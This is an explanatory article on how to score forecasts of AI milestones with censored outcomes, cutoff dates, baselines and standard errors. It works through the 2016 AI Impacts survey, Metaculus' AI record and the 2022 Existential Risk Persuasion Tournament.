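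| Stated forecast | Score if it arrives in year 5 | Score if it has not arrived by year 10 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 50% year 5, 50% year 25 | 5.00 | 1.25 | 3.13 |
| Distorted: 50% year 5, 50% year 10 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The forecaster more than halves her expected penalty by claiming that the milestone is certain to arrive within ten years, although she believes the chance is 50%. A contest that scored AI timelines this way would push the stated timelines towards its cutoff date.

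Rindt and colleagues built a case in which the true distribution scored 3.884 and a false one 1.646. In the product experiment, Penny again beat Hannah, by 0.005 to 0.007, when Taggart and colleagues used survival-CRPS with a cutoff at two months. (The scores are tiny because fewer than 2% of the products fail that early.)

### Shortening the forecast to match the outcome

On the cutoff date, an analyst can learn either when the event happened or that it has not happened yet. To score a forecast against that outcome, the analyst can keep its probabilities for dates before the cutoff, combine everything later into one probability of "not yet", and apply an ordinary proper scoring rule to the result.

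*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) uses this principle for a wide range of scores. Taggart and colleagues prove it for a fixed cutoff, as a special case of earlier work by de Punder and colleagues. The principle works because a shortened forecast is a complete forecast for a question with a known answer.

For the log score, let f(t) be the height of the forecaster's probability curve at time t. The score is

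−ln f(t) if the event happened at a time t before the cutoff

−ln(1 − F(τ)) if it had not happened by the cutoff

If the forecaster gives a probability for each year, that probability replaces f(t). With a continuous curve, switching the unit of time from years to months adds ln 12, or about 2.5, to the score for every event that has happened. Everyone's score changes by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

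For the CRPS, the analyst stops the integral at the cutoff:

∫₀^τ (F(s) − 1[t ≤ s])² ds

where 1[t ≤ s] equals 1 if the event had happened by time s and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this a threshold-weighted CRPS, because it gives full weight to thresholds before the cutoff and none to later ones. Each threshold is a deadline, and on the cutoff date the analyst knows whether the event met every one of them. In the example above, the honest and distorted forecasts both score 1.25 whatever happens, so the forecaster gains nothing from the distortion.

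For a single predicted date, the formula is simpler because the CRPS is the absolute error. The analyst replaces any predicted or actual date after the cutoff with the cutoff, then measures the gap between the two. For the four milestones at the start, Ana's errors are 0, 1, 2 and 2 years, an average of 1.25. Ben's are 1, 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.5, so he is now ahead, ten years before the last milestone arrives.

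Ben predicted 2031 for a milestone that arrived in 2029, and the cutoff reduces his error from two years to one. Counting both years would bring back the fault of survival-CRPS, because dates after the cutoff could then lose him points but never gain him any.

With these scores, the forecasters finish in the right order in the product experiment:

| Score and cutoff | Lucy | Muli | Hannah | Penny | Omar |
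|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, month 6 | 0.627 | 0.440 | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.380 |
| CRPS, month 12 | 1.339 | 0.920 | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.943 |
| Log score, month 6 | 1.475 | 1.140 | 0.546 | 0.711 | 0.786 |
| Log score, month 12 | 2.243 | 1.827 | 0.969 | 1.260 | 1.397 |

Hannah is first and Muli is ahead of Lucy in every row, although about 45% of the products are still working at month 6.

Taggart and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology applied their work to real forecasts of floods and wind. They compared two systems that forecast when rivers near Sydney would pass a flood level within seven days. In over 81% of the 665 forecast rounds, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within the seven days. The threshold-weighted CRPS still distinguished the two systems, with average scores of 3.29 and 3.74 hours (p = 0.031).

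Using these scores for AI milestones is an inference from the theorems, which don't depend on the kind of event. But AI milestones provide much weaker data. The theorems concern expected scores, and luck could average out over the Bureau's 665 rounds. Someone forecasting AI may have only a dozen milestones, most of which share causes.

### One forecast for each year

A ten-year forecast can get its first log score after one year, because the score splits into yearly parts. Suppose Ana and Ben forecast another milestone, giving the probability that it will arrive by the end of each of the next three years.

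| By the end of | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Year 2 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Year 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

These figures imply a probability that the milestone arrives in each year, given that it has not arrived earlier. Statisticians call this the hazard. Ana gives the milestone a 20% chance of arriving in year 2 and an 80% chance of not arriving before then, so her hazard for year 2 is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Her hazards for the three years are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.33, and Ben's are 0.06, 0.074 and 0.080.

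Write h₁, h₂ and h₃ for the hazards. For the milestone to arrive in year 2, it must fail to arrive in year 1 and then arrive in year 2, which has probability (1 − h₁) × h₂. *A Scalable Discrete-Time Survival Model for Neural Networks* (2018) builds its likelihood from products of this kind. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−ln P(year 2) = −ln(1 − h₁) − ln h₂

The first term is the log score of a one-year forecast that the milestone would not arrive in year 1, and the second is the log score of a one-year forecast that it would arrive in year 2. If nothing happens in three years, the sum is

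−ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − ln(1 − h₃) = −ln(1 − F(τ))

which is the log score for an event that has not happened by the cutoff. *Continuous and Discrete-Time Survival Prediction with Neural Networks* (2019) credits Brown (1975) with first noticing that this likelihood has the same form as the one for a series of yes-or-no outcomes.

If the milestone has not arrived by the cutoff, Ana's yearly scores are 0.22, 0.29 and 0.41, which add up to 0.92. Ben's are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.08, which add up to 0.22. An analyst can publish each year's score when the year ends and never has to revise it. The next table also gives the sum of the Brier scores for the three deadlines, which is the CRPS calculated in yearly steps up to the cutoff.

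| Outcome | Ana, Brier | Ben, Brier | Ana, log | Ben, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrival in three years | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Arrival in year 2 | 0.56 | 1.40 | 1.61 | 2.66 |

(Ana's Brier total is the same in both rows by coincidence. Her errors on the three deadlines are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in the first case and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 in the second.)

Three years without the milestone provide little evidence for Ben's forecast over Ana's, even though his Brier total is about a ninth of hers. Ben gave an 80% chance to what happened and Ana gave it 40%, so their log scores differ by ln 2, or about 0.69. Someone who began with equal trust in both should now favour Ben by two to one. If the milestone had arrived in year 2, they should have favoured Ana by nearly three to one, because she gave that outcome a 20% chance and Ben gave it 7%.

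Ana and Ben also each had good reason to expect the lower, and therefore better, Brier total. Ana's probabilities give her an expected total of 0.64 and Ben 0.89, while Ben's give him 0.33 and her 0.58.

The Brier score does not split in the same way. If the analyst applies it to the yearly hazards, Ana's total with no arrival is 0.21 instead of 0.56. Both figures come from proper scores, but they measure different things, so the organiser should say beforehand which one will count. The three yearly scores are also not independent tests, because one misjudgement of the pace of research would affect them all.

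### Medians, ranges and expected dates

Forecasters often give one date, and whether an analyst can score it at a cutoff depends on which statistic it is. Suppose the cutoff is the end of 2035 and two forecasters hold these beliefs:

| Forecaster | 75% chance | 25% chance | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | 2030 | 2038 | 2030 | 2032 |
| Dana | 2030 | 2042 | 2030 | 2033 |

By the cutoff date, the milestone will either have arrived in 2030 or not have arrived. Carl and Dana agree on the chance of each. Suppose that under some formula, Carl's expected score is best when he states his mean, 2032. The expected score for any stated date depends only on the formula and those two chances, which are the same for Dana. So her best answer is also 2032, even though her mean is 2033.

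No formula can reward both forecasters for reporting their mean dates, because a mean depends on how far past the cutoff the later dates fall, and nobody has observed that at the cutoff. Taggart and colleagues prove that this holds for expected dates in general.

An analyst can score a forecaster's median without knowing how she spreads her probability over dates after the cutoff. If she gives the event at least a 50% chance of happening by the cutoff, her median depends only on her probabilities up to then. Otherwise, her median is after the cutoff, and the analyst can treat it as the cutoff date. The same is true of other quantiles, so the analyst can replace every later date, predicted or actual, with the cutoff date and then use the ordinary quantile loss.

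Suppose Carl's 90% quantile is 2034 and Dana's is 2060, which counts as 2035. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2035, Carl's loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and Dana's is zero. If it arrived in 2030, Carl's loss is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and Dana's is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

A range also works if its ends are quantiles. An 80% range from 2029 to 2045 counts as 2029 to 2035, so the interval score uses a width of 6 years instead of 16.

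The headline dates in the AI Impacts surveys are medians of a pooled distribution, so an analyst can score them at any cutoff.

The drawback of scoring quantiles at a cutoff is that many forecasts tie. In the product experiment, Lucy's and Muli's 90% quantiles both fell after month 6 for about 97% of the products, so with a cutoff at month 6, both had an average loss of 0.096 to three decimals. Taggart and colleagues needed 500,000 products to show that Muli was better.

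Similarly, an analyst at the end of 2035 cannot score a median of 2045 differently from a median of 2100. In the experiment, the 10% quantiles often differed, even with the early cutoff. An organiser who wants scores within a few years should therefore ask forecasters for the dates by which they see a 10% or 25% chance of the event, as well as their median date.

### Events that may never happen

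Researchers may abandon an approach before it reaches a milestone, so a sensible forecaster might give "never" a 10% probability. Her cumulative probability then levels off at 0.9, which makes her mean date infinite. It also makes the ordinary CRPS unusable, because if the event does happen, every later year adds at least (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, to her score, and the total is infinite.

With a cutoff, the CRPS can score forecasts that give some probability to "never", because "never" and "after the cutoff" count as the same outcome. The log score also includes both in 1 − F(τ), the forecast probability that the milestone has not happened by τ. The analyst therefore needs no special rule for forecasters who think a milestone may be impossible.

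Such a score cannot show whether "never" was a reasonable forecast. If one forecaster gives a 30% chance by 2035 and 70% to "never", and another gives the same probabilities up to 2035 but puts the remaining 70% between 2036 and 2045, they get identical scores at the end of 2035. Because nothing they say about later years affects the score, these rules give forecasters an incentive to be honest only about dates before the cutoff. A good score in 2035 is therefore not direct evidence for what a forecaster said about the 2040s.

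### Choosing the cutoff

Moving the cutoff can reverse a ranking. In the product experiment, Omar knows more about each product than Muli does, but he overestimates how long it will last. Omar's CRPS is better than Muli's with a cutoff at month 6 (0.380 against 0.440) but worse with a cutoff at month 12 (0.943 against 0.920).

Taggart and colleagues explain the reversal by plotting each forecaster's average Brier score against the deadline. Omar scores better for deadlines up to about six and a half months, where his extra knowledge outweighs his bias, and Muli scores better beyond seven months. A forecaster's CRPS is the area under their curve up to the cutoff, so a later cutoff includes more of the deadlines at which Muli does well.

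Both rankings are valid, because people making decisions about 2030 and about 2040 may have good reason to trust different forecasters. The choice of score matters too, since Omar beats Muli on the log score at both cutoffs. Hannah, who has no bias and at least as much information as anyone else, has the best Brier score at every deadline.

Because of such reversals, the organiser should fix the cutoff when the forecasters submit their dates. If an analyst waits for a dramatic result and then scores everyone, the cutoff will tend to favour forecasters who gave early dates. Publishing the curve of Brier scores by deadline also lets readers see whether another cutoff would have changed the winner.

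Sometimes nobody can set the end of the observation period in advance, because a test's developers may, for instance, run out of money and stop measuring new systems. Jonkers and colleagues show that valid scores still exist if, given what is known about each case, when observation ends is independent of when the event happens. That condition may hold if the developers run out of money, but it fails if they withdraw the test because AI systems have nearly mastered it, since observation then ends just when the milestone is close.

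When the condition holds, the log score needs no adjustment, but the CRPS does, because if the event happens before observation ends, the analyst may not know how long observation would have continued. Jonkers and colleagues weight each later deadline by the probability that observation would still have been going on then, given that it was going on when the event happened. The analyst has to estimate these weights separately from the forecast. In Jonkers and colleagues' experiments, methods that took the weights from the forecast could rank a wrong forecast above the true one.

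### How Metaculus scores dates

Each date question on Metaculus has a range, and if the range has an open end, a forecaster can place probability beyond it. If the event has not happened by the end of the range, Metaculus scores the forecast as a yes-or-no forecast of whether the date would fall later. A forecaster who put 35% beyond the range gets a log score of −ln 0.35, or 1.05, before Metaculus changes the sign and rescales it. This is the valid log score for an outcome censored at the end of the range.

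Under the design in Metaculus' undated announcement *Numerical question updates*, the site calculated that 35% from the part of the forecaster's curve that lay outside the range, so forecasters did not always choose it directly. Metaculus was also considering whether to award points only on a question's end date, even if the event happened sooner.

Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the life of a question, so early resolution can distort it. For example, a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve early only as yes. If the average ended with the landing, forecasters could benefit by forecasting nearly 100% at first and lowering their forecast towards the end. Metaculus therefore continues the average to the planned closing date and scores the time after the landing as zero. Similarly, the yearly log score adds nothing after the year of the event.

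In a review of its record on AI questions, Metaculus calculated the CRPS only within each question's range, which is the threshold-weighted version. It also rescaled every range to run from 0 to 1 so it could average scores for dates with scores for other quantities. As a result, a one-year error on a ten-year range counts as much as a ten-year error on a hundred-year range.

The choice of questions is a bigger concern, because the review covered only the 88 questions about dates and quantities that had already resolved. A question about when someone will announce the first general AI system can resolve soon only if the announcement comes soon. Otherwise it stays open until the end of its range, and a review of resolved questions leaves it out.

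This is the mistake of scoring only the products that failed by month 4. Its effect on the published average is unclear, because many of the 88 questions may have been about quantities other than dates. Metaculus could avoid the mistake by choosing one cutoff date and scoring every date question up to that day, including those still open.

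## Testing a score against a baseline and against luck

A Brier score of 0.21 is poor if nearly every question had an obvious answer, and respectable if most were close to a coin toss. To interpret the score, an analyst needs to know what a simple baseline forecast would have scored on the same questions, and how large a gap between the two scores could be due to luck.

The usual way to combine a score with its baseline is the skill score:

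skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score)/(baseline's average score)

The score is 1 for perfect forecasts, zero for forecasts no better than the baseline, and negative for worse ones. The formula divides the forecasts' average error by the baseline's average error because averaging a separate ratio for each question can be misleading. For example, the *AI 2027* forecast for SWE-bench, which AI Futures Project graded, had 4.2 times the error of a "no change" baseline. If AI Digest's respondents had made that forecast in addition to their four test forecasts, their five ratios would average 1.14, which looks worse than no change, even though their total error would be only 0.41 times that of no change.

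### Choosing a baseline

For yes-or-no questions, the simplest baseline is 50% on everything, which always has a Brier score of 0.25. This baseline is easy to beat when most milestones fail to arrive by the deadline. If 10 out of 32 arrive, a forecaster who gives all 32 the same probability, anywhere from 13% to 49%, will score better than 0.25.

The base rate, the share of questions that resolved yes, is a tougher baseline. If that share is b and someone states p on every question, their average Brier score is (p − b)² + b(1 − b), so b is the best single probability to state on every question. Nobody knows b until the outcomes are in, but a forecaster could have estimated it at the time with Laplace's rule of succession. If s of n earlier questions resolved yes, the rule's estimate of the chance that the next one will is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no earlier questions, this is 50%.

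For a milestone that AI has not reached, the "no change" forecast is a probability of 0%, or slightly above 0% under the log score to avoid an infinite penalty if the milestone is reached.

An analyst who uses a continued trend as the baseline has to choose which trend. A spring 2026 survey asked respondents to forecast the longest time horizon any AI system would reach by the end of the year, measured at an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the record as 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. By the end of December, the record would reach about 3.4 hours if horizons doubled every seven months, or 6.4 hours if they doubled every four. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, so it has no skill relative to the slower trend, whatever the outcome.

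The baseline should also use only what forecasters knew when they answered. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours. The "no change" baseline was therefore 1.5 hours for people who had answered by then and 3.1 hours for those who answered later.

Another group's forecasts make a good baseline because both groups face the same questions, but the comparison is useful only if the groups disagree. The public's median in this survey was 3 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, so all three groups would be about equally accurate for most outcomes.

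A forecasting record is hard to judge without a baseline. State of AI Report's *Predictions* lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 graded forecasts, a hit rate of 48% if partial hits count as misses. That rate would be impressive if the typical forecast had a 20% chance of coming true, and poor if it had a 70% chance.

### Levermore's scoring of the 2016 survey

In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or winning the World Series of Poker. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) scored the median answers. AI Impacts had called a task feasible if a well-funded lab could get AI to do it within a year, so he compared the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey with what AI had publicly done after 6.5 years. He judged that AI could do 10 of the 32 tasks by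 then.

Respondents had given dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Levermore used the highest of these probabilities whose date had passed, so a task with a 10% chance by year 5 and a 50% chance by year 10 counted as 10% between those years. He first published a Brier score of 0.19. The same forecasts scored 0.26 or 0.27 when he made every date 1.5 times later or 1.5 times sooner. He then changed two rulings, and his current figures are in the middle column below.

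The right-hand column is recalculated from his published table of dates. It interpolates linearly between the three probabilities instead of rounding down, and keeps a forecast at 90% after its 90% date.

| Forecast | Levermore, corrected | With interpolated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' medians | 0.21 | 0.216 |
| Every date 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.231 |
| Every date 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.246 |
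| Dates shuffled among tasks | 0.31 (one shuffle) | 0.268 (average of all shuffles) |
| 50% on every task | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| 0% on every task | – | 0.313 |
| 10/32, or 31%, on every task | – | 0.215 |

Levermore thought that rounding down had penalized the experts unfairly, but their score is slightly worse without it. The last row shows a comparison he left out. Someone who knew only that AI would achieve 31% of the tasks, and gave each one a 31% probability, would have matched the experts' score.

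Nobody could have known that rate in 2016, but the experts came close to it. Their interpolated probabilities average 29%, which implies about nine tasks reached, and forecasting 29% for every task would also have scored 0.216. Their score therefore reflects good judgment of the overall pace much more than of which tasks would come first. They did know something about the order, since shuffling their forecasts among the tasks makes the score worse. But their forecasts varied more between tasks than their knowledge justified, and moving each one halfway towards the average would have improved their score to 0.203.

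Levermore's single shuffle was also unlucky. With his rounded probabilities, about 11% of all possible shuffles score at least as well as the real forecasts, so luck could plausibly explain the experts' success in ordering the tasks.

The result is sensitive to individual rulings. Levermore's correction moved StarCraft from reached to not reached, which did not change the score because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. He also ruled that AI could now explain its moves in a game, which raised the score on the experts' 10% forecast from 0.01 to 0.81 and their average over 32 tasks by 0.025. This cut their skill relative to the 31% baseline from 13% to 1%.

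Another disputed task was writing a high-school history essay that would get high marks. In a comment under his post, Levermore said he thought GPT-4 could do it, but he left the ruling at "not reached". Reversing it would raise the experts' score to 0.24, worse than the 0.226 for a flat forecast of 11/32. His 90% range for the number of tasks reached was 7 to 15, which is wide enough to allow several such reversals.

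### A later regrading and a second survey

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander regraded the tasks later in 2023 and counted 11 as reached, including the essay task. The experts' median dates had been too early for six tasks and too late for six, so he concluded that they had no consistent bias. But some outcomes in this tally are censored. All six "too late" tasks had a median date of 2026, and nine others with that date were still open, so they could not yet count as too early.

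AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022, with mostly new respondents, and Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 whether or not AI had already done it. Alexander found that nine tasks had come earlier than the new median dates and none later, but none could have come later because the earliest median date was 2024. It is more telling that eight of the nine came before the date by which the experts gave them a 10% chance of happening. ChatGPT did five of the tasks three months after the survey closed, when the experts' median forecasts for those five had been 4 to 10 years away.

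Alexander suspects that many respondents give a hard but possible task about the same number of years whenever someone asks. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the median date moved back by three years. If he is right, the 2016 respondents did well partly because AI happened to advance around the time they usually predict. Another baseline is therefore to give the most common 2016 answer for every task. That answer, given for 13 of the 32 tasks, was a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten. This baseline would have scored 0.245 with interpolation, and the experts did only slightly better.

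### Metaculus' record on AI questions

Metaculus has a longer record on AI than any single survey, and in 2023 forecasters argued about whether that record was better than chance. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) reported that the site's community forecast had a Brier score of 0.237 on artificial intelligence questions, against 0.126 on all questions. Grilo called the AI forecasts close to random, because forecasting 50% on every question scores 0.25. He also calculated that forecasting 36.5% on every AI question, the actual share that resolved yes, would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community.

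Metaculus answered with a larger set that combined four AI categories. It also reported scores for the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to forecasters with good records.

| Forecast | Brier, 64 yes-or-no questions | Skill | CRPS, 88 dates and quantities | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 0.207 | 17% | 0.096 | 44% |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 27% | 0.103 | 40% |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0 | 0.172 | 0 |

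The baseline for dates and quantities spreads its probability evenly over each question's range.

Metaculus defended the 0.207 score by pointing out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a score of p(1 − p) on a question with probability p, which is worse than 0.207 whenever p is between about 30% and 70%. It then simulated the 64 outcomes, assuming that they were independent and that each community forecast was exactly right. The score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

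So the forecasts could have been well calibrated, but neither calibration nor good coverage proves skill. The 2016 experts did less well on the same test. If their interpolated probabilities had been exactly right and the outcomes independent, their expected score would have been about 0.152, with a standard deviation of 0.037. Their actual score of 0.216 was 1.8 standard deviations worse.

The evidence for dates and quantities is stronger. When Metaculus bootstrapped the 88 questions, the community's average score was as bad as the baseline's in fewer than 0.1% of the samples. But the baseline spreads probability evenly over the range, which is easy to beat, as is a 50% forecast on yes-or-no questions. A forecast based on past trends would probably have scored closer to the community.

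### A standard error over questions

For a forecasting record, the nearest equivalent of a pollster's margin treats the questions as the sample. Let dᵢ be the forecaster's score minus the baseline's on question i, s the standard deviation of these differences, and n the number of questions. The standard error of the average difference is

s/√n

Using the difference on each question removes much of the effect of difficulty, because a hard question usually hurts both forecasts. Here is the calculation for the 2016 experts against 50% on everything, with Levermore's rounding:

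| Experts' forecast | Outcome | Tasks | Difference from 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Not reached | 18 | −0.24 |
| 10% | Reached | 6 | +0.56 |
| 50% | Either | 7 | 0 |
| 90% | Reached | 1 | −0.24 |

The differences add up to −1.2, an average of −0.0375 over 32 tasks. Their standard deviation is 0.31, so the standard error is 0.31/√32, or 0.054. The 95% range runs from −0.15 to +0.07. The experts' lead over someone who knows nothing is therefore smaller than its standard error, even if the 32 outcomes are independent. Their lead over the 31% baseline is 0.002, with a standard error of 0.036. The gap between their forecasts and the same forecasts with later dates is 0.015, half its standard error of 0.03.

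If the differences on Metaculus' 64 questions varied as much, the standard error would be about 0.04, barely less than the community's 0.043 lead over the 50% baseline.

### When outcomes are linked

These standard errors are too small if the milestones depend on one another, just as averaging many polls of one election leaves their shared error in place. Suppose that every pair of score differences has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ), so the n questions are worth only

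n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 32 milestones and ρ = 0.3, this is 32/10.3, or about 3. A correlation of 0.3 doesn't require milestones to move in lockstep. For two milestones that each have a 50% chance, it means that the arrival of one raises the chance of the other to 65%. Adding more milestones barely helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.3, a thousand milestones are worth 3.3.

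The correlation in the formula is between score differences, which can be weaker than the correlation between outcomes. If one forecaster gives a milestone probability p, another gives it q, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, their Brier scores differ by p² − q² − 2(p − q)o. An AI boom that brings two milestones forward improves the first forecaster's score relative to the second's on both questions if she gave both milestones higher probabilities. If she gave a higher probability to only one and a lower probability to the other, the boom improves her relative score on one question and worsens it on the other.

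The experts were below 50% on 24 tasks and above it on one, so a general boom or slump would have largely decided that comparison. If the outcomes had a correlation of 0.3 and equal variances, the 32 tasks would be equivalent to between 4 and 5 independent ones, and the standard error would rise from 0.054 to about 0.14. Against a flat 31%, the experts were lower on 24 tasks and higher on eight, so some of the shared luck would cancel and the tasks would be equivalent to about 13 independent ones. It is therefore easier to test whether forecasters know which milestones will come first than whether their dates are generally too early or too late.

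### Resampling by cluster

Nobody knows the true value of ρ for AI milestones, and it cannot be determined from one set of outcomes. A partial remedy is to group the questions by what they have in common and bootstrap whole groups, including every question from each group drawn. The range is the middle 95% of the resulting average differences.

The 2016 tasks fall fairly naturally into seven groups, though someone else might divide them differently.

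| Group | Tasks | Reached | Experts' total score minus that of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and speech | 6 | 1 | −0.64 |
| Images and video | 3 | 2 | +0.32 |
| Mathematics and physics | 3 | 0 | −0.72 |
| Games | 8 | 2 | −0.40 |
| Robots | 3 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Code, answers and essays | 6 | 5 | +1.44 |
| Songs and novels | 3 | 0 | −0.72 |

One possible draw includes the group for code, answers and essays twice, omits the robots group, and includes every other group once. The total is then +0.72 over 35 tasks, so the experts score worse than a forecast of 50% for every task. Resampling groups gives a standard error between 0.06 and 0.07, somewhat above the 0.054 for separate tasks. The difference arises mainly because AI reached five of the six tasks in one group, and the experts had given most of those five only a 10% chance.

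Seven groups are too few for a trustworthy range. Resampling them also treats the groups as independent, so the range leaves out uncertainty from anything that affects all seven. Its width is better read as a minimum.

### How many questions separate two forecasters

Suppose that one forecaster states the true probability of each milestone and another is off by δ every time. The first can expect a Brier score lower by δ². If the true probabilities are near 50%, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about δ on each question, so the standard error over n independent questions is δ/√n. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the expected gap has to be 2.8 standard errors, which gives

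n = 7.84/δ²

| Second forecaster's error | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 3,136 |
| 10 points | 784 |
| 20 points | 196 |
| 30 points | 87 |

By the same method, confirming the 2016 experts' lead of 0.0375 over a 50% forecast would take about 530 tasks. Correlated outcomes can make these numbers unreachable. If the correlation between outcomes is ρ, any number of questions is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, so adding milestones can't provide the equivalent of 196 independent questions unless ρ is below about 0.005.

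Short-term tournaments can come closer to such numbers. Metaculus ranked AI forecasting bots on up to 402 questions and gave related questions less weight, so the leading bot's answers counted as 237.6 questions. That bot's average score was 13.2, where higher is better, with a 95% range from 8.3 to 18.1. Another bot near the top averaged 7.9, with a range from 4.7 to 11.1. The ranges overlap, but a test of the question-by-question differences might still distinguish the two bots.

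### Are milestones a sample of anything?

An analyst who only wants to know who did better on these 32 tasks needs no standard error, just as someone comparing scores on a single test needs none. The standard error matters for a claim about other milestones, such as that the same experts would beat the same baseline again. That claim treats the 32 tasks as a random sample from a wider class. This assumption is useful because it makes the claim specific enough to be proved wrong and stops people from taking a lead of 0.002 as evidence of skill.

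But nobody draws milestones at random. AI Impacts chose its tasks, and users of a forecasting site tend to ask about things that seem uncertain. This choice affects the score, because a calibrated forecaster expects 0.25 on questions with a 50% chance and 0.09 on questions with a 10% chance. The gap between Metaculus' 0.237 on AI questions and 0.126 on all questions may therefore reflect harder questions more than worse forecasting. Alexander makes the same point about another of Grilo's comparisons, in which the site beat Laplace's rule by 0.88 on 56 AI questions and by 1.25 on all 1,373. In the bot tournament, Metaculus deliberately gave its professional forecasters harder questions than the ones only bots answered, so the professionals' average on their questions cannot be compared with a bot's average on the rest.

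Analysts also select questions after the outcomes are known. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* kept 41 yes-or-no questions and dropped four that had little to do with AI timelines, including one about a paper suggesting that we live in a simulation. Dropping that question seems reasonable, but the choice among reasonable sets can change a score by as much as the difference between Grilo's 0.237 and Metaculus' 0.207. Metaculus says that the best reference class for judging a record is an open question. An organiser can limit the problem by publishing the questions, and the rule for choosing them, before any resolve.

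A published list does not correct for causes that all the questions share. Metaculus notes that a mistake about a driver of AI progress, such as access to hardware, can cause errors in many other forecasts, including the date of general AI. The 32 tasks may be enough to represent other tasks from the same years, but computing power followed only one path in those years. For a claim about how well researchers forecast AI in general, each survey period is closer to one observation. Alexander's grading covers two periods, with respectable results in one and apparently poor results in the other.

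## Using nearer outcomes to judge a longer forecast

Someone who predicts that AI will automate most scientific research by 2040 probably also has expectations for 2028. If she writes those down, an analyst can score them within a few years. It is harder to decide how much the result should change anyone's opinion of the 2040 forecast. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes forecasting extreme risks as a field with slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

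### What a distant forecast implies

A forecaster can find indicators by working backwards from the distant claim. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. It describes the earlier progress that would make the prediction likely, and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. The writer also wished that Anthropic had made its own intermediate predictions.

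The forecaster then has to state how strongly each indicator bears on the distant claim. Suppose Ana gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving by 2040, and her indicator is whether the best score on some test will pass 80% by the end of 2028. She thinks this has a 75% chance of happening if the milestone is going to arrive by 2040, and a 50% chance if it isn't. Her overall probability for the indicator is

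0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60

and an analyst can give this 60% a Brier score at the start of 2029. The same figures fix what Ana should then believe about 2040. If the score passes 80%, her forecast rises to 0.30/0.60, or 50%. If it doesn't, her forecast falls to 0.10/0.40, or 25%.

The weight of a positive result depends on the ratio of the two conditional probabilities, here 0.75/0.50 = 1.5. If Ana had given 60% in both cases, the ratio would be 1. Her 60% forecast would get the same Brier score, but the result would provide no evidence about 2040.

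People with different timelines often disagree about this ratio. In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than the rest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains why the actual scores may not be a good way to decide between the two groups. Some people have long timelines because they consider tests a poor proxy for general ability, so a high score gives them little reason to change their minds. Forecasters should therefore state both conditional probabilities beforehand, so that no one can decide after a bad result that the indicator never mattered.

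### The 2022 tournament

The largest test of this approach so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and experts on particular risks. They answered 172 questions with horizons from a couple of years to the end of the century. For questions that could not be resolved, the organisers partly rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved, according to the institute.

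The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that each group assigned to the results AI later achieved. MATH was also in Steinhardt's contest. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
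| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each figure is the chance a group gave to progress at least that fast, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many such questions, because progress would be faster than its median forecast about as often as slower. Four independent figures from such a group would average 24.6% or less about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or less about 0.1% of the time. But all four results depended on the same few years of AI research, so they are closer to one independent result than to four.

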